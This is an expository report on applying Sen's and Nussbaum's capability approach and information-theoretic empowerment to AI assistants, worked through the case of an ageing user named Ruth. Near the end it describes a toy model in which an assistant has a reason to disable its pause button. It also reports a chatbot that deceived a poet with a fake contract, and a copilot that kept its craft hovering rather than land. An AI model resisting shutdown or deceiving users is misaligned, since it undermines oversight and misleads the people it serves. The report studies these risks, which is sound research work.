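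Their alternative is to align an assistant with norms that suit its social role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate. In their ideal, a good assistant does not presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It gives weight to the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values grow without manipulating them. It also respects other people. They think developers already do this in part, since raters who judge answers for helpfulness and harmlessness are applying norms, whatever the developers call them.

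These norms suit Ruth well in several respects. An assistant that followed them would ask about Saturday, would know that cooking for friends matters to her more than convenience, and would not disconnect anything merely because she might come to accept it. But her assistant's role is less clear. It does the work of a shop assistant, a bookkeeper, a care worker and a companion, and the norms of these jobs conflict. A bookkeeper who noticed a strange payment would question it, while a companion might let it pass.

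Established norms of care can also be restrictive. Negotiation might improve them if people like Ruth took part, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a harm affects most directly. Their proposal specifies what kind of standard an assistant should meet but leaves much of its content open. The capability approach could supply some of that content, such as a norm that a good assistant does not let a user's important options lapse unnoticed. The two approaches are therefore compatible, although a capability theorist would not let negotiation take away a central capability.

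### Where the rivals do better

Preferences and moods are far easier to measure than capabilities. A developer can collect millions of comparisons, and a researcher can ask people how they feel, without first settling on a theory of the good life. Capabilities are hard to observe, as Ruth's skipped lunch showed, and flourishing falls between the two in difficulty. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that current benchmarks mostly grade single answers and that the real test is how users fare over time. For quicker results, it suggests tracking a person's sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others.

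A reward model can also rank almost any two options, which a list of capabilities often can't do. Baber objects that Nussbaum's list does not show how to divide scarce resources or what its entries require. One entry is a life of normal length, which might mean 85 years in a rich country today, though few people in history have lived that long. A legislature could settle such details over time, but an assistant choosing between two suppers has to decide right away.

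Many daily tasks don't need the extra theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a learned reward for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Ruth's past orders, for example, are a good guide to which butter she likes.

Preference satisfaction is also the most deferential of these aims. Nussbaum herself says that the view comes from respect for people and their actual choices. An assistant that follows Ruth's wishes needs no opinion about how a woman of 78 should live, whereas one that protects her capabilities needs someone to decide which of them are central and how much of each is enough. Whoever decides may be wrong, or may be a company that benefits from a wrong answer. The capability approach removes much of this danger by leaving Ruth free to turn an opportunity down. But an assistant could still disregard her wishes by repeatedly offering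 to help her cook after she has said that she is tired of cooking.

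## A formal definition of assistance based on capabilities

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, Alex London and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University use the capability approach to build a mathematical model of what it takes for an AI system to help someone. The model combines a minimum that everyone is entitled to with a test based on each person's considered values. An assistant that meets both standards must take into account what Ruth cares about and cannot treat her contentment as proof that she has enough.

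London and Heidari wanted to distinguish real help from features that merely work. In an article by Carnegie Mellon University, London asks how many people bought an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and no longer use it. Under an earlier formal model by Newman and colleagues, a robot assists a person whenever the two pursue a goal the person set. London and Heidari find this too broad, because the goal may be trivial and the means unacceptable.

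### From resources to reachable lives

Ruth's resources, *x*, include her money, her kitchen, information and whatever she can buy, such as the assistant. Her personal characteristics, *c*, include her eyesight, her memory and her skill as a cook. Her social conditions, *s*, include bus routes and her friends' attitudes. Sen's notation has no separate term for social conditions, so London and Heidari added one.

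With the same groceries, Ruth can give a dinner for four friends or eat alone for a week. A pattern of use, *f*, is one way of turning what she has into a life:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *b* lists the functionings that make up that life. The set of all the lives she can reach is

*Q* = {*b* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *x* she can obtain and some *f* open to her}.

Because each *b* describes a whole way of living, *Q* shows which functionings Ruth can have together. She chooses *x* and *f*, but she cannot change *c* or *s* when she chooses.

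An *interaction* is anything a person or an AI system does that changes the resources Ruth can obtain, her characteristics or her social conditions. The model also covers people who never use the system, such as an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home.

### The minimum and the best available lives

*Q* contains miserable lives as well as good ones, so its size is a poor measure of Ruth's freedom. London and Heidari assess *Q* from two points of view.

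One is the minimum that any person can claim. A function *r* rates each life on a list of fundamental capabilities, for which they suggest Nussbaum's ten, and θ gives the threshold for each capability. The lives that meet every threshold form the set

*Q*∗ = {*b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ θ}.

London and Heidari call this set a person's *real freedom*. They argue that everyone is entitled to a set that contains at least one life, because people who disagree about what is good still share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan.

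Nussbaum would let each nation set the thresholds, but in this model they depend only on the person's characteristics, *c*. London and Heidari include *c* because some disabilities are so profound that a person could never reach the usual level. But if the thresholds for someone with a progressive disease, such as Ruth, fall with every ability she loses, an assistant can keep meeting them while doing less and less for her. A developer who lowers a threshold should therefore have to show that no available support would bring the person up to the old one.

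The other point of view is Ruth's own, represented by a function *v* that rates each life on each of her goals, such as hosting friends and keeping her privacy. *v* reflects her considered values, whereas *u* stands for any other preference she might act on. Acting on *u* is harmless in a trivial choice, such as which pencil to pick. When the choice is momentous and *u* conflicts with *v*, London and Heidari call acting on *u* a breakdown in agency.

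In Sen's version, *v* gives each life a single number. London and Heidari let it give a list of numbers, so that nobody has to put friendship and privacy on one scale. One life *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Ruth's best available lives are those that nothing else in *Q* dominates:

*M* = {*b* in *Q* : no *b*′ in *Q* dominates *b*}.

Suppose Ruth can live quietly with full privacy, which scores 1 for hosting and 3 for privacy, written (1, 3). She can also entertain often with a paid helper in the room, which scores (3, 1). Neither life dominates the other, so both belong to *M*. A life that scores (1, 1) is excluded because both of these lives dominate it.

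Most people's best available lives also meet the thresholds, since most plans require health, company and freedom of movement. A climber who loves steep mountains and refuses safety gear is an exception. The model can represent this conflict between a person's values and the social minimum, which a single measure of welfare would not show.

### Two conditions for permissible interactions

London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for an interaction to be morally permissible. A prime marks the sets as they stand afterwards.

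- **The threshold condition:** if *Q*∗ contained at least one life before, *Q*∗′ must contain at least one too.
- **The best-lives condition:** for every life *b* in *M*, *Q*′ must contain a life *b*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*).

The threshold condition is deliberately weak. An interaction that reduced Ruth's acceptable lives from a hundred to one would pass. London and Heidari accept this because the thresholds mark a social minimum and do not measure how well her life is going. She might also reasonably give up some options for something else. The best-lives condition rules out many of the losses that the threshold condition allows, but an interaction that passes both can still be wrong for another reason.

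Under these definitions, an assistant that adds reachable lives and removes none always passes both conditions, because every life in *M* remains available as its own equal alternative and every life in *Q*∗ still meets the thresholds. For designers, a switch that really restores the old arrangement can therefore matter more than a finely tuned guess about what Ruth wants.

### Two assistants for Ruth

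Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3. Ruth's best available life now scores 3 for privacy but 1 for hosting, because shopping for a dinner confuses her.

Assistant A plans the shopping with Ruth, checks what is already in the cupboard and takes her through the recipe. London and Heidari describe a similar system for an older adult in early cognitive decline who has begun buying the same items twice and struggling with her budget. Ruth's diet improves with Assistant B, which orders ready meals and reports her day to Anna, but she has no way to live unwatched.

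| | Hosting, privacy (*v*) | Health, control over surroundings (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's life now | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Life that A adds | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Only life that B leaves | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

If health is the only capability with a threshold, and the threshold is 2, both assistants pass the threshold condition. A also passes the best-lives condition, because Ruth can go on living as she does now and can also reach (3, 3). B fails it because her privacy score would be 1, below the 3 she had before.

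Now suppose that control over one's surroundings also has a threshold of 2. B leaves Ruth at 1, so none of the lives available to her meets both thresholds, and B fails the threshold condition too. The assistant and its effects are the same as before, and only the list of protected capabilities has changed.

The list affects how serious the wrong is, because London and Heidari treat emptying *Q*∗ as a setback to a person's basic interests. The list matters even more when a developer does not know what Ruth values, because without *v* nobody can apply the best-lives condition and only the thresholds remain. An assistant tested against health alone could then do everything that B does and still pass.

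Using all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities would prevent a developer from protecting health and ignoring the rest. But to fail B on control over one's environment, someone would still have to argue that this capability covers reports to a daughter or the choice of what to have for dinner.

### Trade-offs and lost options

Ruth also values her health. Adding it as a third goal gives her present life (1, 3, 2) and life with B (1, 1, 3). B still fails, because the gain in health cannot make up for the loss of privacy. It could if the scores were combined into a single total. With equal weights, her present life totals 6 and life with B totals 5. If health counts three times as much, the totals are 10 and 11, so whoever set that weight would decide whether Ruth lives under observation.

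The same feature can make the condition too strict. Suppose an assistant makes (3, 2) reachable but needs a microphone that is always on, so (1, 3) is no longer reachable. The assistant fails the condition, even though Ruth might gladly give up a little privacy for a full table. If she has thought about the exchange and wants it, the separate scores don't reflect her values accurately, and the assistant would pass under a *v* that ranked (3, 2) above (1, 3). Whether it passes therefore depends on how carefully someone has asked her what she values. Letting her turn the microphone off would avoid the problem.

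The condition is less strict about options Ruth would currently turn down. Suppose A made (3, 3) her only possible life. She could no longer go to a restaurant, spend a dull evening alone or eat a frozen pie, but A would still meet the condition, because (3, 3) is at least as good as her old best life on both goals.

Nussbaum rejects the tradition in economics that values a set of options by the best use a person can make of it, because she holds that freedom is valuable in itself. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) follows that tradition. It sets the value of a person's capabilities equal to the highest value she can reach by using any one of them, so removing all the others does not lower that value. London and Heidari's model is better because it protects all the best lives open to Ruth when her values don't rank one above another. But it has trouble with Sen's example of Natasha,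 who loses the freedom to choose when the authorities order her to spend the evening exactly as she had planned.

One repair is to add making her own decisions to Ruth's goals. Any life in which the assistant decides for her would then score lower. This works only for people who value making their own decisions, and Nussbaum would also want to protect people who don't.

### Weak benefit and assistance

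An assistant can meet both conditions by doing nothing, so London and Heidari define benefit separately. An interaction *improves* a set of lives if the new set contains a life at least as good as each life in the old set, and a strictly better life for at least one of them.

If the interaction improves *Q* only by the standard of some passing preference, *u*, the benefit is weak. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that plays music without the owner having to reach for a phone. It adds something to *Q*, but for most owners it changes neither their access to fundamental capabilities nor their best available lives. They disagree here with Danaher and Sætra, who argue that any new option increases a person's moral freedom.

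Assistance requires a meaningful benefit. A system may improve people's real freedom, as when it finds earthquake victims in a collapsed building, or it may help them advance their life plans, as when it lets a small business owner build a website she could not have afforded. Once someone is above all the thresholds, London and Heidari would generally judge further help by her life plan. B therefore gets little credit for raising Ruth's health from 2 to 3, because she had already reached the threshold.

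The same feature can be assistance for one person and a weak benefit for another. Cooking for friends is part of what makes life good for Ruth, so it belongs among the goals that *v* measures. Her neighbour may cook only because she has to eat, in which case ready meals could serve her just as well and leave her more time for the garden.

The definitions, applied literally, cause problems in two kinds of case. Suppose Ruth can live only the quiet life, which scores (1, 3), and an assistant adds the sociable one, which scores (3, 1), without removing anything. She now has a real choice about how to live, but the new life does not dominate the old one. Under ordinary dominance, the definition therefore does not count the change as assistance with her life plan, even though London and Heidari describe introducing a new way of pursuing a plan as assistance.

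The other difficulty is that the formula for improving real freedom leaves out people who start below a threshold. It requires an old life in *Q*∗ to improve on, and they have none. Yet London and Heidari regard lifting someone over a threshold as the most significant benefit of all. A developer could fix this by also counting any change that takes *Q*∗ from empty to non-empty. The threshold condition does not apply to people below a threshold either, so London and Heidari add a minimal duty not to reduce their access to basic capabilities any further.

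A harder conflict would arise if B were the only way to get Ruth enough to eat. B would then lift her over the health threshold but fail the best-lives condition, because it would take away her privacy. Both conditions are necessary, and neither takes priority. Someone who thinks B should feed her anyway needs a theory of when it is right to override what she values.

Successful assistance also creates a risk, because people who rely on a system for something critical to their lives become vulnerable to its faults. If Ruth stops keeping her own shopping list because A does it so well, an outage on Saturday morning could leave her worse off than she was before A arrived.

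### Coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

London and Heidari classify the ways of wronging Ruth by how someone influences her and whose goals the result serves. The one influencing her is a person or an organisation, such as Anna or the developer, and the AI system is the instrument. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) likewise treats whoever sets the system's constraints as the primary coercer.

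*Coercion* works by force or threats. Someone can coerce Ruth by threatening to make her options worse unless she chooses from a restricted set that they have no right to impose. Suppose Anna says she will stop driving her mother to the doctor unless Ruth accepts the daily reports. Whether this is coercion depends partly on whether Anna is entitled to stop, which we can't determine from the sets alone. Companies can coerce people too. If most job openings move to a few websites, the websites' owners can demand private information from anyone who wants to see the openings.

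*Deception* distorts what Ruth believes about her options. B might conceal how much it records, or a meal company might pay to have Ruth told that the fishmonger no longer delivers. Someone can also misrepresent Ruth's characteristics, by telling her that she can no longer manage a recipe when she still can. A person with memory loss may be unable to check this. London and Heidari add that some chatbots encourage users to think the chatbots have feelings, which can lead people to disclose sensitive information or follow bad advice.

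*Exploitation* differs in its purpose. Someone steers Ruth towards a life because it brings material gain to himself or a third party, whether or not it is among her best available lives. He may use threats or lies but need not. Once Ruth relies on A, its provider could triple the price, explain the new terms honestly and obtain her free agreement, and on some accounts the deal would still be unfair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer compares the division of gains in such a deal with the division an ideal market would produce, while Angela Ballantyne would give the largest share to a party who is badly off.

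An openly unfair offer may add an option without removing any, and so pass the best-lives condition. London and Heidari can still condemn it because they follow Nussbaum in counting fair treatment as part of affiliation, and unfairness can push a person below the affiliation threshold. Their account of exploitation therefore depends on listing affiliation as a capability. If only health had a threshold, the model would provide no grounds for objecting to the offer.

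*Domination* is the most general of these wrongs, and includes both exploitation and unjustified paternalism. The dominating party has enough power over Ruth's information or circumstances that she does what he wants, regardless of what she values. His aims may go beyond money, as when someone who controls what a social media platform displays uses that control to build a political movement. Unjustified paternalism differs from other domination in that it aims at what someone else takes to be Ruth's good.

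Republican political theory, which concerns freedom from arbitrary power, goes further. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies it to AI with the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave is still unfree. By that standard, a provider that can rewrite Ruth's assistant at will, without answering to anyone, dominates her even if it never changes anything. London and Heidari's definition also mentions power, but its two conditions compare Ruth's options before and after an interaction, so they don't cover power that the provider hasn't used. Protecting Ruth against unused power requires something else, such as a contract she can enforce or a competing service to which she can move her records.

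Telling these wrongs apart also requires evidence about motives. Suppose the assistant keeps steering Ruth away from the fishmonger and towards a brand of ready meals. This may be paternalism if Anna chose that setting because she worries about the stove, or exploitation if the provider earns a commission on each meal. Ruth's options are identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell them apart from the assistant's conversations alone. The contracts and design documents would be more informative.

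### Competence, time and measurement

For simplicity, London and Heidari limit the model to adults who are competent to make their own decisions, so it suits a user with a physical disability well. Ruth can probably make most of her own decisions today, but she may not be able to in a few years, and some people with intellectual disabilities never will. For people who cannot decide for themselves, London and Heidari point to substituted judgment, which still requires someone to know what the person values.

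The model also covers only one moment, with *c* and *s* fixed, although London and Heidari recognise that practice builds skills and that age can take them away. Suppose A receives an update and begins to plan the menus by itself because that is faster. Ruth's options are the same on the first evening, so a test then would detect no loss, but after a year without practice she may be unable to plan a dinner.

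Ruth's disease will narrow her options over the year whatever the assistant does, so repeating the test at the end would not be enough. A fair test would compare what she can do after a year of using A to what she could have done by then without it. Nobody can observe both, so a developer would need evidence from other users.

London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and AI developers, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that they planned to use it in workshops and teaching material. They do not intend it to become software that certifies compliance, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if someone tries to build that. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that a system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply this conception, and that its list of fundamental capabilities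 is difficult to compile. *Q* is even harder to estimate because it consists mostly of lives Ruth has never lived.

Parts of the formal model are easier to test. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) presents an AI model with a person's problem, told from her point of view, and checks whether the advice is feasible given her health, social position and surroundings. People often don't mention these constraints. For example, Ruth may ask how to get to the market without saying that she gets lost when she changes buses. A good result would show that the AI model can infer something about *c* and *s*, but not that it understands what Ruth wants from the market.

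In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves propose an informal audit of the conversion factors that designers assume their users have. They imagine a company that uses AI to choose which patients with diabetes will receive nutritious meals. The programme will fail some of the patients who need it most if the company assumes that everyone has a freezer and a microwave.

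They also discuss a real American algorithm that used healthcare spending to predict who was ill. It wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, because spending reflects illness only among people who can get care. An auditor could similarly ask whether A assumes that Ruth can read a small screen or remember a question long enough to answer it. This check is practical because it requires no estimate of *Q* or *v*. For the same reason, it can show that Ruth is able to use the assistant, but not that the assistant serves anything she values.

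### Life plans that are still forming

London and Heidari hold *v* fixed as well and leave changes in values to later work. Some evidence suggests that the users this report is about do change their views. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of AI agents in the home to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. The healthy participants resisted adopting an agent, partly because they feared it would make dementia more likely. But if their memory began to fail, they wanted immediate access to one that knew them well.

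Participants already in decline wanted an agent to ease the burden they felt they were becoming on their caregivers, and thought it might one day speak up for them. This was a small group reacting to imagined products, and the two groups were made up of different people. Still, their reactions suggest that the privacy score Ruth would have given before her diagnosis may be a poor guide to what she wants now, and that her considered values may include relief for Anna.

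A deeper objection is that a person may not have a settled *v* at all. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that London and Heidari's kind of assistance presupposes an already formed life plan, while many of the most consequential decisions come earlier. Someone choosing a direction in life may still be finding out what a possible future means and whether it is worth having, so an assistant that claims to advance her plan may be helping to form it.

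Ji builds on a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they confront a transformative and often irreversible choice as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They *convert* when something pushes them into a new outlook before they can resist it, and they *drift* when small steps commit them to a path without their noticing. Opting does not guarantee a good life, and people can also drift into one. Ji worries that AI systems can make conversion and drift look like opting by presenting a ranked list of paths and letting the user pick one.

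One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised his work for months, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and named a place in his town where he should meet an agent to sign it. When nobody came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Ji is less interested in the lie than in how the chatbot changed the future the guard thought he could have.

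Ruth is more likely to drift. Suppose the assistant starts paying all her bills in March and answering her friends' messages in May. In August it stops suggesting recipes because she has declined three in a row. She could reverse each change, so each passes both of London and Heidari's conditions, but by autumn she is living in a way she never decided on.

Ji would judge AI systems by whether they protect *meta-capacity*, the socially supported ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. The idea comes from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argues that people learn to aspire through role models, institutions and chances to experiment, and that these are unequally distributed. Ji wants systems to state what cannot be predicted, to fit their guidance to how much support a person has and how harmful a mistake would be, and to help people return to options that earlier advice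 closed off.

If Ruth were considering a care home, an assistant could compare prices and staffing, but it could not tell her what living there would come to mean to her. Following Ji, it should admit this and perhaps suggest a trial month before she gives up her flat.

London and Heidari have a partial answer. They base the minimum on the ability to form and revise a life plan as well as pursue one, and practical reason is on Nussbaum's list. A demanding threshold for practical reason would protect much of what Ji means by meta-capacity, but the best-lives condition still could not be applied until someone specified *v*. Ji relies on individual cases and philosophical argument, so it is unclear how often AI systems weaken people's ability to choose in this way.

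The objection is weak in the case of Saturday's dinner, because Ruth has cooked for friends for decades and knows what it means to her. It is much stronger for a student who asks a chatbot what to study, and for a man with a lifelong intellectual disability whose family has always planned his days. The man may need to try several ways of spending a week before anyone, including him, can say which an assistant should help him keep.

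## Empowerment as a measure a machine can compute

London and Heidari's conditions refer to *Q*, the set of all the lives Ruth could lead, and nobody can list those lives. Machine learning has a simpler measure related to capability, called *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions can influence future states. A program can calculate it exactly in a small simulated world and estimate it in a larger one, and several research groups have trained assistants to increase it.

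### Influence measured in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to give artificial agents a motive that did not depend on any particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) write in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the idea was to unify drives as different as accumulating money, becoming a gang leader and keeping a good blood sugar level. Someone with money, followers or good health can do more to shape what happens next.

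The measure treats the world as a communication channel. A person puts a signal in by acting, and the later state of the world is the signal that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that actions can carry through it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the one-step version:

ℰ(*s*) = max over *p*(*a* | *s*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

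Here *s* is the present state, *A* is the person's action and *S*′ is the state that follows. The *mutual information*, *I*, equals *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*), the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty left after learning the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do, not on what she usually does. For empowerment over several steps, *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state at the end of it.

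Suppose Ruth can ask for fish or soup. If the shop always sends what she asks for, her choice determines which arrives, and she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the shop gets one order in ten wrong, knowing her choice still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what will arrive, so she has 0.53 bits. If it picks her dinner at random, she has none. When each action always has the same result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of futures she can bring about and tell apart, so four such futures give 2 bits and eight give 3.

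The formula for empowerment has no term for goals or rewards. In an assistance game, the machine has to work out whether Ruth wants the fish. To compute empowerment, it needs only a list of the actions open to her and a model of their effects. Clearing a blocked hallway raises her empowerment whichever room she is heading for. Such a measure could be valuable for a user with very little speech, whose goals are hard to learn.

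Empowerment also behaves like capability in several of the cases above. Gandhi had more empowerment than the famine victim because he could have eaten. Ruth loses some when Anna disconnects the stove, and she doesn't get it back by deciding that she likes ready meals. Groceries add little to her empowerment if she cannot cook them.

The link between empowerment and Sen's work came late. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues say their paper *AvE* (2020) was the first to use empowerment to assist real people. They hope to protect users' autonomy but cite neither Sen nor Nussbaum. Heitzig and Potham name the capability approach as their inspiration, but for a different measure, which they propose instead of empowerment.

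### Assistants trained to empower people

Du and colleagues added a multiple of the human's empowerment to a robot's ordinary reward. Their example is a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person to get through, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening the remaining door and one of the two that lead to the same place.

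In one simulation, four heavy blocks surround a person in the middle of a grid. The robot can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. One robot inferred the goal from the person's movements. When it had only two candidate goals to consider and one was right, it succeeded in all 100 trials, taking 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded in 55% of trials when neither candidate was right, and in 50% when every square was a candidate. It failed by putting a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The empowerment robot succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps on average.

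Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft with an AI copilot's help. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in such a game, so Du and colleagues rewarded the copilot for the variety of positions the craft could drift into from each state. Successful landings rose from 17% with an ordinary copilot to 33%. Participants also reported more control over the craft, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

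When the reward for empowerment was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and would not let it land, because landing ends the game and with it every other option. Ruth's dinner also requires giving up options, since she eventually has to settle on four guests and a fish. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem with the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant that protected those choices would be working against the family's decision.

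Instead of the maximum in the formula, their method uses the mutual information between the actions the person actually takes and later states, which they call *effective empowerment*. A machine can learn this from recorded behaviour without calculating every possible future. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen, using a program trained to imitate human players rather than real people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with their assistant, compared with 69 with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the pair scored 8.4 with their assistant and 6.0 with the random one.

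Calculating empowerment from a person's actual behaviour makes it easier to learn but a poorer measure of capability. If Ruth always does the same thing on a Saturday, her action carries no information. Her effective empowerment is then zero, the same as if she had no choice, however many other things she could have done.

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment says something about how well people achieve their goals. If *J* is the average reward that the person obtains and β is how reliably she chooses what she values, then

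√ℰ ≤ (β/*e*) *J*

for an assistant that looks far enough ahead. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Ruth would have to be no more likely to care about a dinner with friends than about the angle of a teaspoon.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. When a programmer writes something predictable, her typing conveys little information about where the program is going. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. To train it, they took existing programs, truncated them at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest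 continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a set threshold.

With this assistant, a simulated programmer solved on average 192% more problems than with a baseline trained to imitate the code without choosing where to stop. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, 78% of whom said they would rather use the empowering assistant than one that suggested up to 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The participants were solving programming puzzles, so the study supports only the narrow conclusion that people like an assistant that stops before it starts deciding for them.

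Under this method, Ruth's assistant would add the usual milk and bread to her order and leave the main course to her. The method would work less well if she had served fish every Saturday for years, because the assistant could easily predict her choice and would make it for her. Like Sen's Natasha, she would get what she wanted without having chosen it.

### Twelve television channels

Suppose Ruth can bring about four distinguishable futures on a Saturday evening. She can read, telephone her sister, go for a walk or watch the one channel her television receives. Her empowerment is then 2 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose to add twelve channels, which would give her sixteen futures and 4 bits, over making it possible for her to have friends to dinner again, which would give her five futures and 2.32 bits.

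*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs cases in which the option with the most empowerment gives a person vast influence over things that matter to none of her possible goals. Another option would let her achieve every one of those goals, but its empowerment can be lower by an arbitrarily large amount. If a person can reliably achieve many different goals, she must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but a large amount of empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can achieve any of them.

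Economists had met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered three plausible rules for comparing sets of options:

- Every set with a single option offers the same freedom, because there is nothing to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

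Together, these rules imply that the freedom a set offers depends only on how many options it contains. If Ruth could only host a dinner, or only watch channel 40, she would have no choice in either case, so the two sets offer equal freedom. Adding a walk to both leaves them equal. Repeating such steps can replace every option in a set with a different one without changing its score. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle of counting options "naive".

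The rule about single options is the main problem, since it treats being able only to host and being able only to watch channel 40 as equally free. Sen's reply that same year, *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, holds that nobody can judge how much freedom a set of options gives without considering how people value the options, and suggests supplementing the measure with their preferences. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that such a combined ranking is fully consistent only if the person's preferences already agree with the measure of freedom wherever that measure gives a ranking, in which case the measure adds nothing to her preferences.

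Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, finds "profound arbitrariness" in counting options, but describes a promising middle course. His example is Jill, a graduate who has not decided between teaching and civil engineering. If her preference were fixed and known, only the better career would matter. Since she might come to prefer either, she has a reason to want both available. On this approach, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might turn out to have.

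On some Saturdays Ruth wants company, and on others she wants a book or a walk. If she would never choose any of the twelve extra channels over what she already has, they add nothing to her freedom, but the dinner does add to it, because she sometimes wants company. This conclusion depends on ruling out some preferences. If Ruth might want anything at all, the set with the channels is best on some evenings and the set with the dinner is best on others, so we can't say which set gives her more freedom.

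### Counting goals instead of futures

Heitzig and Potham's measure starts from the goals a person might have. For each possible goal *g*, they define *C*(*g*) as the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced for any delay. Her *individual power* is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

where the sum covers all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that two certain successes count for more than four coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. The formula asks what would happen under each goal in turn, so the assistant never has to guess which goal Ruth actually has. If she can choose among four goals and be certain of success, she has 2 bits, as before.

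The measure differs from empowerment when people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends soup whenever she asks for fish, and fish whenever she asks for soup. Her order still determines what arrives, so her empowerment is 1 bit. A quick learner would start asking for the wrong dish, but if Ruth doesn't remember to, her chance of getting the fish she wants is zero. For the same reason, an assistant with this aim will sometimes check an instruction. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a user chooses wrongly 10% of the time, and the best policy is to ask for confirmation once.

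The result depends on how someone divides the world into goals. If each of the thirteen channels is a separate goal, the channels again score higher. If "watch television" is one goal, the extra channels add nothing and the dinner scores higher. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many variants distort the score. To avoid needing an independent list of goals, they propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but this means counting futures again. Another suggestion is to draw the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. That list would probably include dinner with friends and leave out channel 40, without using any information about Ruth herself.

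Their assistant would also have a troubling reason to keep itself running. In their toy example, an assistant lets a person pause it unless pausing would reduce her power too much. If a pause would lower her power from 100 bits to 90, the assistant leaves the pause button working only if it predicts that she will press the button less than about one time in eleven. The more Ruth depends on the assistant, the more she loses when it stops, and the stronger its reason to disable the button. To limit excessive dependence, Heitzig and Potham would require the assistant to plan for a small chance that it will break down, which should lead it to choose ways of helping that leave people able to manage alone. They have analysed these behaviours mathematically but have not yet tried the measure with people.

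### When helping one person disempowers another

All these assistants except Heitzig and Potham's account for only one person's power, but Ruth shares her life with Anna. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines *bystander disempowerment* as the effective empowerment a bystander would have with a reference assistant minus what she has with the trained one. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her.

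They prove that this happens, even without malice, when an assistant often enough takes actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment. If it takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, she loses at least 2 bits. She ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions make up for that loss.

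Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. They trained one assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
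|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

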